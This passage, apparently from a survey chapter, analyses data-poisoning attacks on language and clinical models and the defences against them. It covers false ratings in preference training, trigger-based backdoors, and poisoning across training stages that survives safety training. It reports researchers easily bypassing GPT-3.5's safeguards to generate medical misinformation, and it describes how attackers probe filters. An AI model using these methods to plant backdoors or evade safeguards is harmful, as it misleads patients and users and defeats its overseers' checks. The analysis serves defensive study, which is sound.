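where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model. If training has doubled the probability of an answer, r is log 2, or about 0.69. If nothing has changed, r is zero. Hillel and colleagues write the KTO objective as

L_KTO = average of [ 1 − σ( f × β × (r(x, y) − z₀(x)) ) ]

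Training adjusts the model to minimise this loss. Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. z₀(x) measures how far the model's answers to x have moved overall from the reference model's, and β controls how strongly training reacts to changes in r. The loss falls when the model gives approved answers more often than it used to, and disapproved answers less often.

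Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one y_w and a rejected one y_l. Its objective is

L_DPO = − average of log σ( β × (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) )

This loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. An attacker can contribute a preference pair by marking the false answer as preferred and the true one as rejected.

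Neither formula has a term for whether the answer is true or who rated it, so if the attacker rates the answer about the jungle as good, it counts as good. The operator has to do any checks on the answer or the rater before the ratings reach this stage.

### Invented animals, false news and insecure code

Hillel and colleagues first tested how much false knowledge this kind of training can put into a model when the attacker writes the examples directly. They built a training set of 2,000 examples, 10% of which paired an ordinary question with a false answer marked as approved. The trained model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of answers to open questions. Preference training can therefore change what a model states as fact, as well as its style.

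The next experiment limited the attacker to prompts and ratings, again with 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000. In the test, the model chose between a true and a false statement about the invented animal. It chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards. When the attacker's prompts included the ordinary question, the figure rose to 65%.

These are large changes, but random guessing between two statements would give 50%. The simpler attack therefore left the model, which had nearly always rejected the false claim, with no real preference. The stronger version made it moderately prefer the false claim.

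The attack worked better with false financial news. The researchers invented headlines, such as one reporting a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. After training, the model chose the false statement 80.7% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. The starting rate was that high because small models are often uncertain about such questions. Hillel and colleagues argue that their result is therefore conservative, since the attack had to overcome a noisy starting point. But a model that is already uncertain may be easier to influence.

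In a third test, the attacker rewarded code that connects to a financial website without checking the site's security certificate. Such code works, but it lets someone on the network impersonate the site. The model chose the insecure version in 53% of multiple-choice questions and wrote it in 60% of its answers to open coding tasks. The open coding result is the most worrying, because a programmer who asks for code can get the flaw without choosing it from a list.

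The results were very different for open-ended questions about facts. When Hillel and colleagues used training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples with 10%, 30% or 40% poisoned, the model went back to the answers it gave before the attack. False content appeared only in a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, where it affected 16% of answers. The 5,000 false ratings in that run had far less effect than 200 examples that the attacker could write directly. The researchers expect larger amounts of poisoned data to close this gap, but they have not shown it.

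The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to replace its knowledge with a new claim. That would explain why the code attack worked, since models have seen plenty of code that skips the certificate check. If so, an attacker who only rates answers is more dangerous when the model already sometimes behaves in the harmful way. For example, it might be easier to make a medical chatbot omit a warning it already sometimes omits than to teach it about a non-existent drug, although the researchers tested neither.

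The DPO results were weak too. With 10% of the data poisoned, Hillel and colleagues report the false claim in 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open answers. The wording does not make it entirely clear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase over the untrained model. They call these effects comparable to those of KTO, but on either reading 11% is far below 51% or 65%. The test shows that the problem is not entirely specific to KTO, but it gives little reason to think that the two methods are equally vulnerable.

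None of the attacks greatly changed the model's score on a short general-knowledge benchmark, which stayed at about 60% after the attack with the invented animal. An operator who relied on such a benchmark would release the poisoned model.

The experiments were also more controlled than a real attack would be. A script, not an attacker in a live chat, built the training sets from prepared statements and assigned the ratings. The researchers checked separately that models comply with the prompts, but Zephyr's real answers sometimes had extra text around the false statement, so rating them might teach the model that statement less effectively.

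### Why honest ratings don't cancel false ones

In the earlier example, four people rated the same answer out of 10, so each rating directly counteracted the others. Most ratings in a chatbot's training data don't do this because they concern different questions; a user who approves a pasta recipe, for example, hasn't expressed a view about wags.

Hillel and colleagues tested dilution with the false financial news. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false statement 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any poison. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples there were and much less on their share of the data. (Other researchers have found something similar in pretraining.)

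Their proposed explanation is that the false ratings all push the model's parameters in the same direction, while ordinary ratings push in directions that have little to do with it. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose each poisoned example moves the model by an amount a towards the false answer. Each ordinary example moves it slightly towards or away from that answer, at random, by a typical amount s. After one pass over the data, the total movement towards the false answer is roughly

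N_p × a, plus or minus √N_c × s

where N_p is the number of poisoned examples and N_c the number of ordinary ones. With N_p = 100, N_c = 10,000, a = 1 and s = 0.1, the total is 100 plus or minus 10. The ordinary examples outnumber the poisoned ones by a hundred to one and still barely affect the outcome.

The operator usually trains on small batches, one after another, so a larger training set means more batches. If the size of each step stays the same, each poisoned example has about the same effect as it would in a smaller set, whereas in an average its weight would shrink. If the operator instead trained on a fixed number of examples drawn at random, a larger pool would help because fewer of the attacker's examples would be drawn.

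*PoisonBench* (2024) assessed 21 language models and found that the effect of an attack rises log-linearly with the proportion of poisoned data. This need not contradict the point above. If the training set stays the same size, the number of poisoned examples rises with the proportion, so such a finding can't show which of the two matters. *PoisonBench* also found that larger models are not inherently more resistant to poisoning.

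Honest ratings cancel false ones when they concern the same question. If hundreds of people ask about the S&P 500, see a false answer and disapprove of it, their ratings counteract the attacker's. Nobody else asks about the invented animal, so there are no honest ratings to counteract the attacker's. Many programmers do ask for code like the insecure example, but the insecure version runs well, so many of them would probably approve it, and their honest ratings would help the attacker.

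The evidence on dilution is still limited. The 73% comes from multiple-choice questions about false news, where guessing would give 50%, and the ordinary data was a public collection of rated answers on other subjects. Hillel and colleagues did not dilute the poisoned data with ratings from people who knew the right answer.

### What each attacker controlled

A claim such as "0.3% of the data is enough" means little unless it specifies what the attacker could do with that 0.3%. Researchers call this the attacker's privilege. An attacker with only an ordinary user's access is unprivileged, while one who can edit the training data is highly privileged.

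| Study | Attacker | Prompts | Answers | Ratings | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Paid annotator | Writes them | No control | Gives them | 0.5% corrupts the reward model, about 5% the chatbot |
| Wu and colleagues | Dishonest annotator or intruder | No control | No control | Reverses selected ones | 0.3% nearly always succeeds in the best case |
| Sun and colleagues | User of a coding assistant | Writes them | Edits them | Accepts or dismisses | A few samples plant a backdoor |
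| Chen and colleagues | Chatbot user | Writes them | Influences them through the prompt | No control | 1% raises toxicity, but results are erratic |
| Hillel and colleagues | Chatbot user | Writes them | Influences them through the prompt | Gives them | 10% changes multiple-choice answers and code, but hardly any open answers about facts |

The percentages in the last column are not comparable because the studies used different models, goals and tests. The best evidence that privilege matters comes from within Hillel and colleagues' study, where the attacker who could write answers succeeded on 93% of open questions.

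A rating button is therefore somewhat safer than a text box for corrections, but corrections are what hospitals most want from clinicians. The nurse in the referral example supplies the label itself, so her access is closer to that of the attacker who writes the examples than to that of a chatbot user with a thumbs-up button. But the hospital knows who she is, while a chatbot operator may know only a user's email address.

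Privilege also includes the freedom to choose which items to rate. Wu and colleagues' attacker gains a lot by reversing the verdicts closest to the target. An anonymous chatbot user has more of this freedom than a paid annotator, who usually can't choose items, because the user can ask about the same subject repeatedly.

### Filters and mixed training data

One objection is that no sensible provider trains directly on whatever its users approve. Providers can discard suspicious ratings, mix the rest with data from paid annotators, and test the new model before releasing it. Hillel and colleagues, who used open models, partly accept this objection and note that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. They also contacted major providers about the attack.

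Some safeguards are publicly known. Sun and colleagues report that two code-generation systems, Pangu-Coder and CodeFuse, discard samples with syntax errors. A third system, Jigsaw, ignores feedback when the user has changed the suggestion too much. These filters keep out broken or irrelevant code, but an attacker can easily write malicious code with correct syntax. OpenAI combines users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other reward signals, but this did not prevent the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

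In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) suspect that the data for later stages of training gets less scrutiny than the web text used for pretraining. Companies know that strangers can poison the web, but most of the later data comes from private sources, which may seem safer. Banerjee and Aarne give user ratings as an exception, since outsiders can poison them without breaking into anything. Their view of how carefully companies check the data is a judgement that isn't based on measurements.

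None of the experiments described here attacked the training of a live commercial chatbot, so they don't show how many false ratings would get past a particular provider's filters, how much weight those ratings would carry, or whether the provider would notice the result. Hillel and colleagues also didn't test their attack against filters of their own, although a few simple ones might work.

An operator could ignore ratings on prompts that dictate possible answers to the model, since few honest users have reason to write them. The attacker might respond by varying the wording. Hillel and colleagues found that a mixture of wordings worked as well as a single one on multiple-choice questions and slightly better on open ones. A filter for particular phrases would therefore probably fail, but one that recognises dictated answers might do better. An operator could also limit how many ratings it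 accepts from each account. With a limit of ten, 200 false ratings would require 20 accounts, which is an obstacle only if accounts are hard to get.

Training a reward model first may also help. KTO and DPO train the chatbot directly on the ratings, whereas a reward model adds a stage that the attack has to survive. Rando and Tramèr's attack needed ten times as much poison at this stage. The added stage might be an even greater obstacle to new falsehoods, because the reward model can only reward answers that the chatbot produces, and a chatbot with no information about wags will rarely produce the attacker's false answer by itself. It would protect less against insecure code, which the chatbot already writes sometimes. Hillel and colleagues did not test training with a reward model.

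An attacker can also learn about the filters by trial and error. Sun and colleagues describe submitting several groups of harmless samples, each designed to satisfy different possible rules, and checking after the next update which groups affected the system. The attacker then writes malicious samples to fit. Each experiment has to wait for an update, so the attacker gets hundreds of attempts a year if the operator retrains every night, but only two if it retrains twice a year.

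## How much bad data does harm, in general and in medicine

In the test with false financial news, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. If that is true in general, collecting more honest contributions won't protect a model much and will make the false ones harder to find.

The share of bad data can still matter, because some attackers are limited to a fixed number of false records and others to a fixed share of the data. A records clerk might manage twenty false entries a day, whether the database holds ten thousand records or ten million. A hospital that supplies a tenth of the data for a shared model will still supply a tenth if every contributor's records grow at the same rate, so the number of false records it could add grows too.

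The harm also depends on the stage of training at which bad data enters. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text (pretraining), then on example requests with good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then on preference feedback. Someone who publishes false web pages can add bad data to pretraining, a contractor who writes example answers can add it to fine-tuning, and a user who gives answers a thumbs-up can add it to preference training. Later stages may weaken what the model learned earlier.

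### When a fixed share is malicious

In 1988 the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved a limit on what any learning method can guarantee when an attacker controls a fixed share β of its examples. To guarantee an error rate below ε, the method needs

β < ε / (1 + ε)

The referral letters show where this comes from. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 honestly labelled letters. Fifty of them describe a brief loss of vision, which is always urgent, and these 50 look alike to the classifier. An attacker adds 50 more such letters labelled "routine", so the classifier now has 50 of these letters with each label. It would have the same data if loss of vision were routine and the attacker had added 50 letters labelled "urgent". No method can tell these two situations apart, so every method risks choosing the wrong label in at least one of them, which would misjudge 5% of all genuine letters.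 The attacker supplied 50 of the 1,050 letters, which is 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%.

Collecting more letters doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same. Random mistakes are much less serious in theory. If every label has the same chance of being flipped, and that chance is below one half, enough data will still reveal the right answer. The limit also assumes that the operator has no other source of truth. If the hospital had checked a few letters on loss of vision itself, those would settle the question.

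The attacker in this example only had to match the number of honest letters on one subject. If a condition appears in one letter in 10,000, a million letters contain about 100 honest examples of it, and roughly 100 false ones, or 0.01% of the data, are enough to cancel them. Like the invented animal, a trigger phrase that nobody else uses has no honest examples to cancel. An attack with a secret trigger also leaves the model's ordinary error rate unchanged, so a guarantee about that error rate does not protect against it.

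### 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many documents such an attack needs. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on the standard amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter (a token is a word or part of one), which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice the standard amount.

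They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text, and by the end of training the rise was over 200. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect changed little between the two, even though the share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model. One possible reason is that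 larger models learn from fewer examples, which would make up for the extra clean text.

Souly and colleagues then took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. Putting many of them in the same training batch made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate training steps to learn the new behaviour.

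They found much the same in fine-tuning, where the trigger was meant to make a chatbot obey harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. But the extra examples were all harmless requests, and the number of harmful requests with proper refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples. The experiment therefore shows that adding unrelated data does little to weaken the attack, but it didn't test whether adding thousands of refusals would.

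The number 250 is also easy to over-interpret, because it was the middle of the three amounts Souly and colleagues tried in pretraining, and it applies to a crude behaviour that anyone would notice once the trigger appeared. They don't know whether more complicated behaviour would take more examples, and their largest model was small by commercial standards. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They did not test whether a fault planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training, and they state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

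### Poison at more than one stage

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied data poisoning across fine-tuning and preference training. They fine-tuned four open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. They poisoned a refusal example by adding a fixed phrase to the request, asking for an honest answer, and replacing the refusal with a harmful reply. Poisoning 2% of the refusals (90 examples) was enough to make a model comply with more than 90% of the harmful requests containing the phrase.

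Clean preference training then brought this figure close to zero, so an operator who tested the finished model would think the fault had gone. But the earlier poisoning still made a later attack easier. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned only the preference data for DPO, they had to poison 2% of it before the smallest model complied every time. When they had also poisoned 0.5% of the refusals, poisoning 1% or less of the preference data gave nearly the same result.

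The difference was greater when they trained through a reward model. Neither poisoning 5% of the comparisons nor poisoning the fine-tuning data had a meaningful effect alone, but together they brought the harmful behaviour back. Rando and Tramèr had found that about 5% was enough without poisoning an earlier stage, though they used other models. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training switches the backdoor off without removing it.

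The fine-tuning part of the attack needs few examples. Half a percent of the refusals is about 22 examples, or less than 0.1% of the whole fine-tuning set. The paper also reports that splitting a fixed amount of poisoned data between two stages works better than putting it all in one. It compares 0.5% of the refusals plus 1% of the preference data with 1.5% of the preference data alone. The preferences came from the same Anthropic collection that Rando and Tramèr used, in which 1% is about 425 comparisons. If Sanderson and colleagues used all of it, the split attack took roughly 450 examples and the other roughly 640, so splitting the data helped the attacker even more than their comparison suggests.

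These results are for a single attacker who used the same phrase at both stages. Few people have access to both kinds of data, but a contractor who writes example answers for a hospital's chatbot could also have an account for rating them.

### False articles in a medical corpus

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested how false medical text affects a model by simulating an attack on The Pile, a large public collection of training text. Most of the medical terms in The Pile occur in PubMed abstracts and papers, which experts review, but a considerable number come from web pages that anyone can publish. NYU Langone, where part of the team works, explains that an attacker could hide false articles in a page's invisible code shortly before data collectors copy the page.

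Alber and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write the articles, including a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. According to the paper's supplement, generating 50,000 articles cost less than $100, and bypassing the model's safeguards took little effort. TechSpot reports that the study covered 60 topics, split equally among general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The researchers left some topics unpoisoned as controls.

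They then trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens each. One model was trained only on clean text. For each of the other six, false articles on one of the three fields made up 0.5% or 1% of all the training text. (TechSpot describes these as percentages of the text on the chosen field, but the supplement's token counts show otherwise.) The poisoned models produced more harmful statements than the clean one, both about the attacked topics and about unrelated medical topics.

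The researchers next looked for the smallest amount that did measurable harm, this time with false articles about vaccines. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes their finding that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to write. The increase is probably in percentage points, because the researchers judged hundreds of passages by hand, too few to detect a relative increase that small. TechSpot adds that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this level of poisoning, but we can't tell how much of that the poisoning caused without the rate for a clean model.

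The result is less certain than the headlines make it seem. In a summary for doctors, Carew notes that the study used only one training dataset and gives a P value of 0.038, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the poison had no effect. The researchers trained their own models, which were much smaller than GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, although NYU Langone writes that the team injected misinformation into those two.

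Alber and colleagues estimate that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, which was trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. This assumes that the poisoned share of the training data has to stay at 0.001%. If the number of poisoned articles matters instead, as it did for Souly and colleagues, the original 2,000 might be enough. I think the larger estimate is more plausible, because Souly and colleagues used a trigger that appeared nowhere else, whereas The Pile contains a lot of accurate text about vaccines, and a larger collection would contain more. Neither study tested this directly, but either attack would be affordable.

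### Why the benchmarks missed it

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. These were questions from medical licensing and entrance exams, questions about research abstracts, and two medical sections of a general knowledge test.

The benchmarks ask a model to choose between prepared answers, but the researchers found the harm by having the models complete open phrases, such as a vaccine's name followed by "risks", and reading the results. A model can therefore pick the right option in an exam and still write something dangerous when completing an open phrase. The benchmarks also cover so many subjects that only a few questions would concern any one attacked topic. Another possible reason is that models this small do little better than guessing on medical exams, which would leave their scores little room to fall.

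Alber and colleagues also tried three common remedies on poisoned models with 4 billion parameters. They told the models to follow evidence-based medicine, gave them relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned them on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harm. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two remedies may work better on a chatbot that has been.

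### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Their own remedy leaves the model unchanged and checks its output against a knowledge graph, a collection of facts that each link two concepts by a relationship, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache". Theirs has 21,706 concepts and 416,302 facts, which a program extracted from PubMed.

GPT-4 first breaks a passage into statements of the same form. A second program then matches each concept and relationship to the nearest entry in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". If the graph does not contain the resulting claim, the system marks the statement as false. For a negative statement such as "aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke", it looks up the positive claim, fails to find it, and marks the negative statement as true.

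The check caught 91.9% of the harmful passages. Of the passages it flagged, 80.3% were really harmful. The usual summary of these two figures is the F1 score, which is

2 × 0.803 × 0.919 / (0.803 + 0.919) = 0.857

This result is weaker than it looks, because the check also flagged more than half of the harmless passages. The supplement gives the overall accuracy as 78.1%, and only one mixture of harmful and harmless passages fits all three numbers. Out of every 1,000 passages, about 715 must have been harmful. The check caught 657 of them and missed 58. It also flagged about 161 of the 285 harmless passages, or 56%.

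A chatbot in use should produce far fewer harmful passages than that. Suppose 7% of its answers are harmful and the check performs as before. Out of 1,000 answers, it would catch 64 of the 70 harmful ones but also flag about 525 harmless ones, so only one warning in nine would be right. Doctors would soon learn to ignore it. The check might still help choose which answers a second, more thorough system should examine. It would still flag correct claims that are too new to be in the graph, since it treats anything missing as false.

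### Measured and borrowed figures in healthcare

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) opens with a radiology system that starts to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients, and nobody notices for years. The system fails because an insider added about 250 poisoned images to its training set of a million.

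This case is hypothetical. Abtahi and colleagues built eight attack scenarios from 41 earlier studies and ran no experiments. The scenarios cover medical images, clinical chatbots, scheduling, organ transplants and other uses. They rate their confidence in five scenarios as medium and in three as low. A high rating would have required direct support from experiments relevant to healthcare.

Their claim that 100–500 poisoned examples are enough, whatever the size of the dataset, is based on measurements, but mostly from outside medicine. The image attacks mainly used standard collections of everyday pictures, with only some medical ones. For language models, they rely on Souly and colleagues for the idea that the number needed stays constant. Those experiments used text documents and a secret trigger, which is very different from making a model miss tumours on X-rays.

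Some figures also changed when other papers cited them. Abtahi and colleagues, citing Rando and Tramèr, write that 100–250 false examples are enough to attack a clinical chatbot through human feedback, with a success rate of 60–75%. In Rando and Tramèr's study, a number in this range corrupted only the reward model, and corrupting the chatbot itself took roughly 2,000.

If the attacker doesn't use a trigger, correct images may also outweigh the 250 false ones. Suppose 1% of the million images show early cancers in the targeted group, with correct labels. The model would then train on 10,000 correct examples alongside the 250 false ones, and it isn't obvious that the false ones would have enough influence. A mark hidden in the false images would avoid this problem, but the attacker would then need a way to put the same mark on future patients' scans. The attack would be more plausible for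 a rare cancer with only a few hundred correct examples. Abtahi and colleagues argue that repeated passes over the data turn 250 images into 750 to 1,250 exposures, but those passes repeat the correct images too.

The detection times are also estimates. The paper gives 6 to 12 months in many cases and several years in others, and describes these figures as expert judgement with inherent uncertainty.

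### Why clinical data is hard to protect

Abtahi and colleagues are more convincing when they describe how hospitals work. Radiology technicians, laboratory staff, records clerks and research coordinators all enter or edit data as part of their jobs, and a shared model may draw on data from hundreds of hospitals, clinics and laboratories. An attacker with one of these jobs doesn't need to break into any system, and their false entries can look exactly like their genuine ones. The usual quality checks are meant to catch technical faults and obvious mislabelling, which a careful attacker can avoid.

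Patients can also supply false data. In one scenario, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. Software that writes up consultations adds their stories to the medical records, and the hospital later trains an AI system on those records. Abtahi and colleagues have low confidence in this scenario and know of no precedent for it. Still, checking staff accounts would not stop it, because the doctor who signs the record is honest.

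The true label may also arrive late. An operator can often check within days whether a letter about a broken wrist was urgent, but may need years to establish whether an organ went to the right patient. According to the paper's estimate, a bias in a transplant model could take three to five years to show up in the outcomes. An operator who retrained the model every month would by then have released 36 to 60 new versions, each potentially trained on records that earlier versions had influenced.

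Harm from poisoning takes longer to detect when there are few cases. Suppose a hospital sees 50 cases of a cancer a year in one group of patients and normally misses 10% of them, or five. Poisoning raises this to 15%, or seven or eight. Chance alone often changes the number missed in a year by two, so one year's figures are weak evidence of a change. The difference would stand out from ordinary variation only after about four years of records.

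Even when the difference does stand out, it can look innocent, because medicine already treats some groups worse than others, partly because of its own formulas. For decades, doctors in the United States estimated kidney function with an equation that took race into account. According to Abtahi and colleagues, the equation delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation until it was removed in 2022. If a poisoned model began to miss disease in the same patients, investigators would probably suspect biased historical data long before sabotage, and the saboteur could keep contributing data in the meantime.

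Comparing records across patients and hospitals could help detect coordinated false data. Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy laws, such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe, hinder this. Their more careful passages describe practical hurdles rather than a ban. Both laws allow some security monitoring, but hospitals must document and justify it, and many prefer not to take the risk.

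Abtahi and colleagues propose running several models side by side, including older versions and models from other companies, and investigating whenever their disagreements cluster in one group of patients. A saboteur who poisoned one hospital's data would affect only some of the models. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the method in clinics or worked out how many false alarms it would cause. The method would also be less useful if all the companies had trained on the same poisoned web pages.

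None of these studies documents a deliberate poisoning of a clinical system in use. Alber and colleagues simulated their attack, and Abtahi and colleagues describe their scenarios as projections. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a successful one might look like ordinary bias and hospitals rarely look for poisoning. But without documented cases, nobody can say how often such attacks occur, and no data support the paper's prediction that one will certainly happen.

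An attacker may also have easier options than poisoning. Some medical chatbots look up documents while they answer, or carry out tasks themselves. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns that an instruction hidden in a web page or a clinical note is often a more pressing risk for these chatbots than poisoning.

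## Judging contributors by what they contribute

A careful attacker's false entries can look genuine when someone checks them one at a time. But the operator usually has many entries from the same person, and can use them to estimate how far to trust the next one. The operator needs something to compare them with, such as answers it already knows, other people's labels, or the model's own output. Each comparison depends on an assumption about how people behave, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to exploit it.

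### Test questions

The simplest method is to mix items with known answers into the ordinary work and count each contributor's mistakes on them. The referral hospital could have two consultants agree on the labels for 200 old letters, then send each nurse a few of these among the new ones. This assumes that the nurses can't tell the old letters from the new ones and so treat both the same way.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of test questions should be the square root of the number of labels a person provides. A nurse who labels 400 letters would get 20. That is enough to expose someone who guesses, because they would get about ten wrong, but it barely separates a nurse who is right 90% of the time (two mistakes expected) from one who is right 80% of the time (four). An attacker who lies about a random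 2% of letters would pass all 20 about two times in three, since 0.98²⁰ is 0.67. An attacker who lies only about one clinic's patients would always pass if no test letter came from that clinic.

People can also learn to spot the tests. If the pool of test questions is small, the questions repeat and workers flag them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adds that annotators can defeat the tests by colluding.

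*Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) describes a case where test questions seem to have made the data worse. Paid workers compared video quality. The researchers invited back 26 people who had behaved suspiciously in earlier studies, and their answers suggested they were using the files' metadata, which gave away the expected answers. The researchers then wrote new test questions without this clue and used them to reject 38.8% of submissions.

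The effect on the ratings was large. One level of compression should have been invisible and scored close to zero on average. Its average score was −1.6 with no test questions, −1.9 with the old ones and −0.1 with the new ones. The old questions probably kept the people who read the metadata and rejected some who had watched the videos.

Test questions also need a right answer, which preference feedback often lacks. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* proposes using only comparisons whose answer is highly certain. These comparisons are likely to be easy, though, so they would miss people who lie only on hard ones.

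### Error rates from overlapping labels

If several people label the same items, the operator can estimate how reliable each person is without knowing any of the correct answers. The standard method comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which developed it for patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies it to anaesthetists who rate patients' health and dentists who assess teeth.

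The method gives each contributor a confusion matrix, a table of how often they choose each label for each kind of item. For example, nurse A might be cautious and nurse B reluctant to call anything urgent:

| | Letter is really urgent | Letter is really routine |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse A marks it urgent | 95% | 30% |
| Nurse B marks it urgent | 70% | 2% |

The probability that the true label is c, given everyone's labels, is then proportional to

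π_c × h₁(ℓ₁ | c) × h₂(ℓ₂ | c) × …

Here π_c is the share of all letters whose true label is c, and h₁(ℓ₁ | c) is the probability that the first contributor labels a letter ℓ₁ when its true label is c.

Suppose 20% of letters are urgent. If A marks a letter urgent and B marks it routine, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.057 for urgent and 0.8 × 0.30 × 0.98 = 0.235 for routine, so the letter has a 20% chance of being urgent. If A marks it routine and B marks it urgent, the chance is 38%. A vote would tie in both cases, but B's "urgent" is stronger evidence than A's.

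The operator doesn't know these percentages at the start. It estimates them with the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm:

1. Guess the true label of each letter, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out each nurse's error rates and the share of urgent letters.
3. Use these figures in the formula to calculate new probabilities for each letter's label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each letter partly as urgent and partly as routine according to its probabilities, until the figures settle.

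Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, use a simpler version that gives each person a single accuracy p. With K possible labels, the best weight for that person's vote is

log( (K − 1) × p / (1 − p) )

With two labels, someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. Someone who guesses at random gets zero. Someone who is right only 10% of the time gets −2.2, so their answers count as votes for the other label.

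The Dawid-Skene model assumes that people behave consistently and that their errors are independent given the true label. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that the model also ignores how hard each item is. Honest people often violate these assumptions, because a confusing letter misleads several of them at once. The algorithm would count the nine general practitioners with the same textbook as nine independent pieces of evidence, then lower its estimate of the specialist's accuracy because she disagreed with them.

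Colluders can exploit the same weakness. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) describes a method for finding them by comparing how often each pair of contributors agrees. The method splits contributors into two groups, using the pattern its model predicts for agreement rates among honest people. It doesn't show which group is honest without further information, so the operator must either trust one contributor or assume that most are honest.

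With one trusted person, the method can in principle cope with a hostile majority. It needs more than K² honest contributors with distinct error patterns, where K is the number of labels, so two labels require at least five. It also assumes that attackers can't see honest people's labels, which may not hold among colleagues who share an office.

The operator can collect more labels for some items than for others. *Confident in the Crowd* (Burke and Klein, 2021) simulates a system that asks more people only when the answer is uncertain, and as a last resort consults an expert who costs five times as much. A simple majority vote was right 71% of the time and used about 21 workers per question. Weighting people by how often they had agreed with the consensus raised this to 78% for about the same cost. Methods that calculated the probability of each answer were more accurate still, and became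 cheaper as they learned about the workers.

Some of these methods start with a prior belief about each person, which stops a newcomer from earning full trust too quickly. For example, the operator could start each new nurse with ten imaginary labels, six correct and four wrong. If her first three labels agree with the consensus, her estimated accuracy is 9/13, or 69%, instead of 100%.

Burke and Klein criticise test questions because people's reliability can change, but the reliability of their simulated workers never did. A running average reacts slowly to someone who turns hostile. An insider with 950 correct labels out of 1,000 could then give 50 false ones in a row and still score about 90%.

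The same method now also combines labels from language models. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses two models to classify comments in code, starting from 400 examples that people had labelled. When two labellers disagree, their answers don't show which one is wrong, so the estimates must depend heavily on these 400 examples. The two models may also make the same mistakes.

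### When each item gets only one label

Where each document goes to only one person, Lockhart and colleagues compare that person's label with the only other opinion available, that of the classifier. Their trust score for contributor i is

T(i) = number of i's labels that match the classifier's / number of labels i has given

Their algorithm, PRUNE, works through the documents in batches:

1. The classifier labels every document in the batch.
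2. Each document goes to one contributor, chosen at random, who returns a label.
3. The system updates everyone's trust score.
4. It keeps the labels from contributors whose score is above a fixed threshold, or in another version above the group's average.
5. It trains the classifier further on the labels it has kept, and moves on to the next batch.

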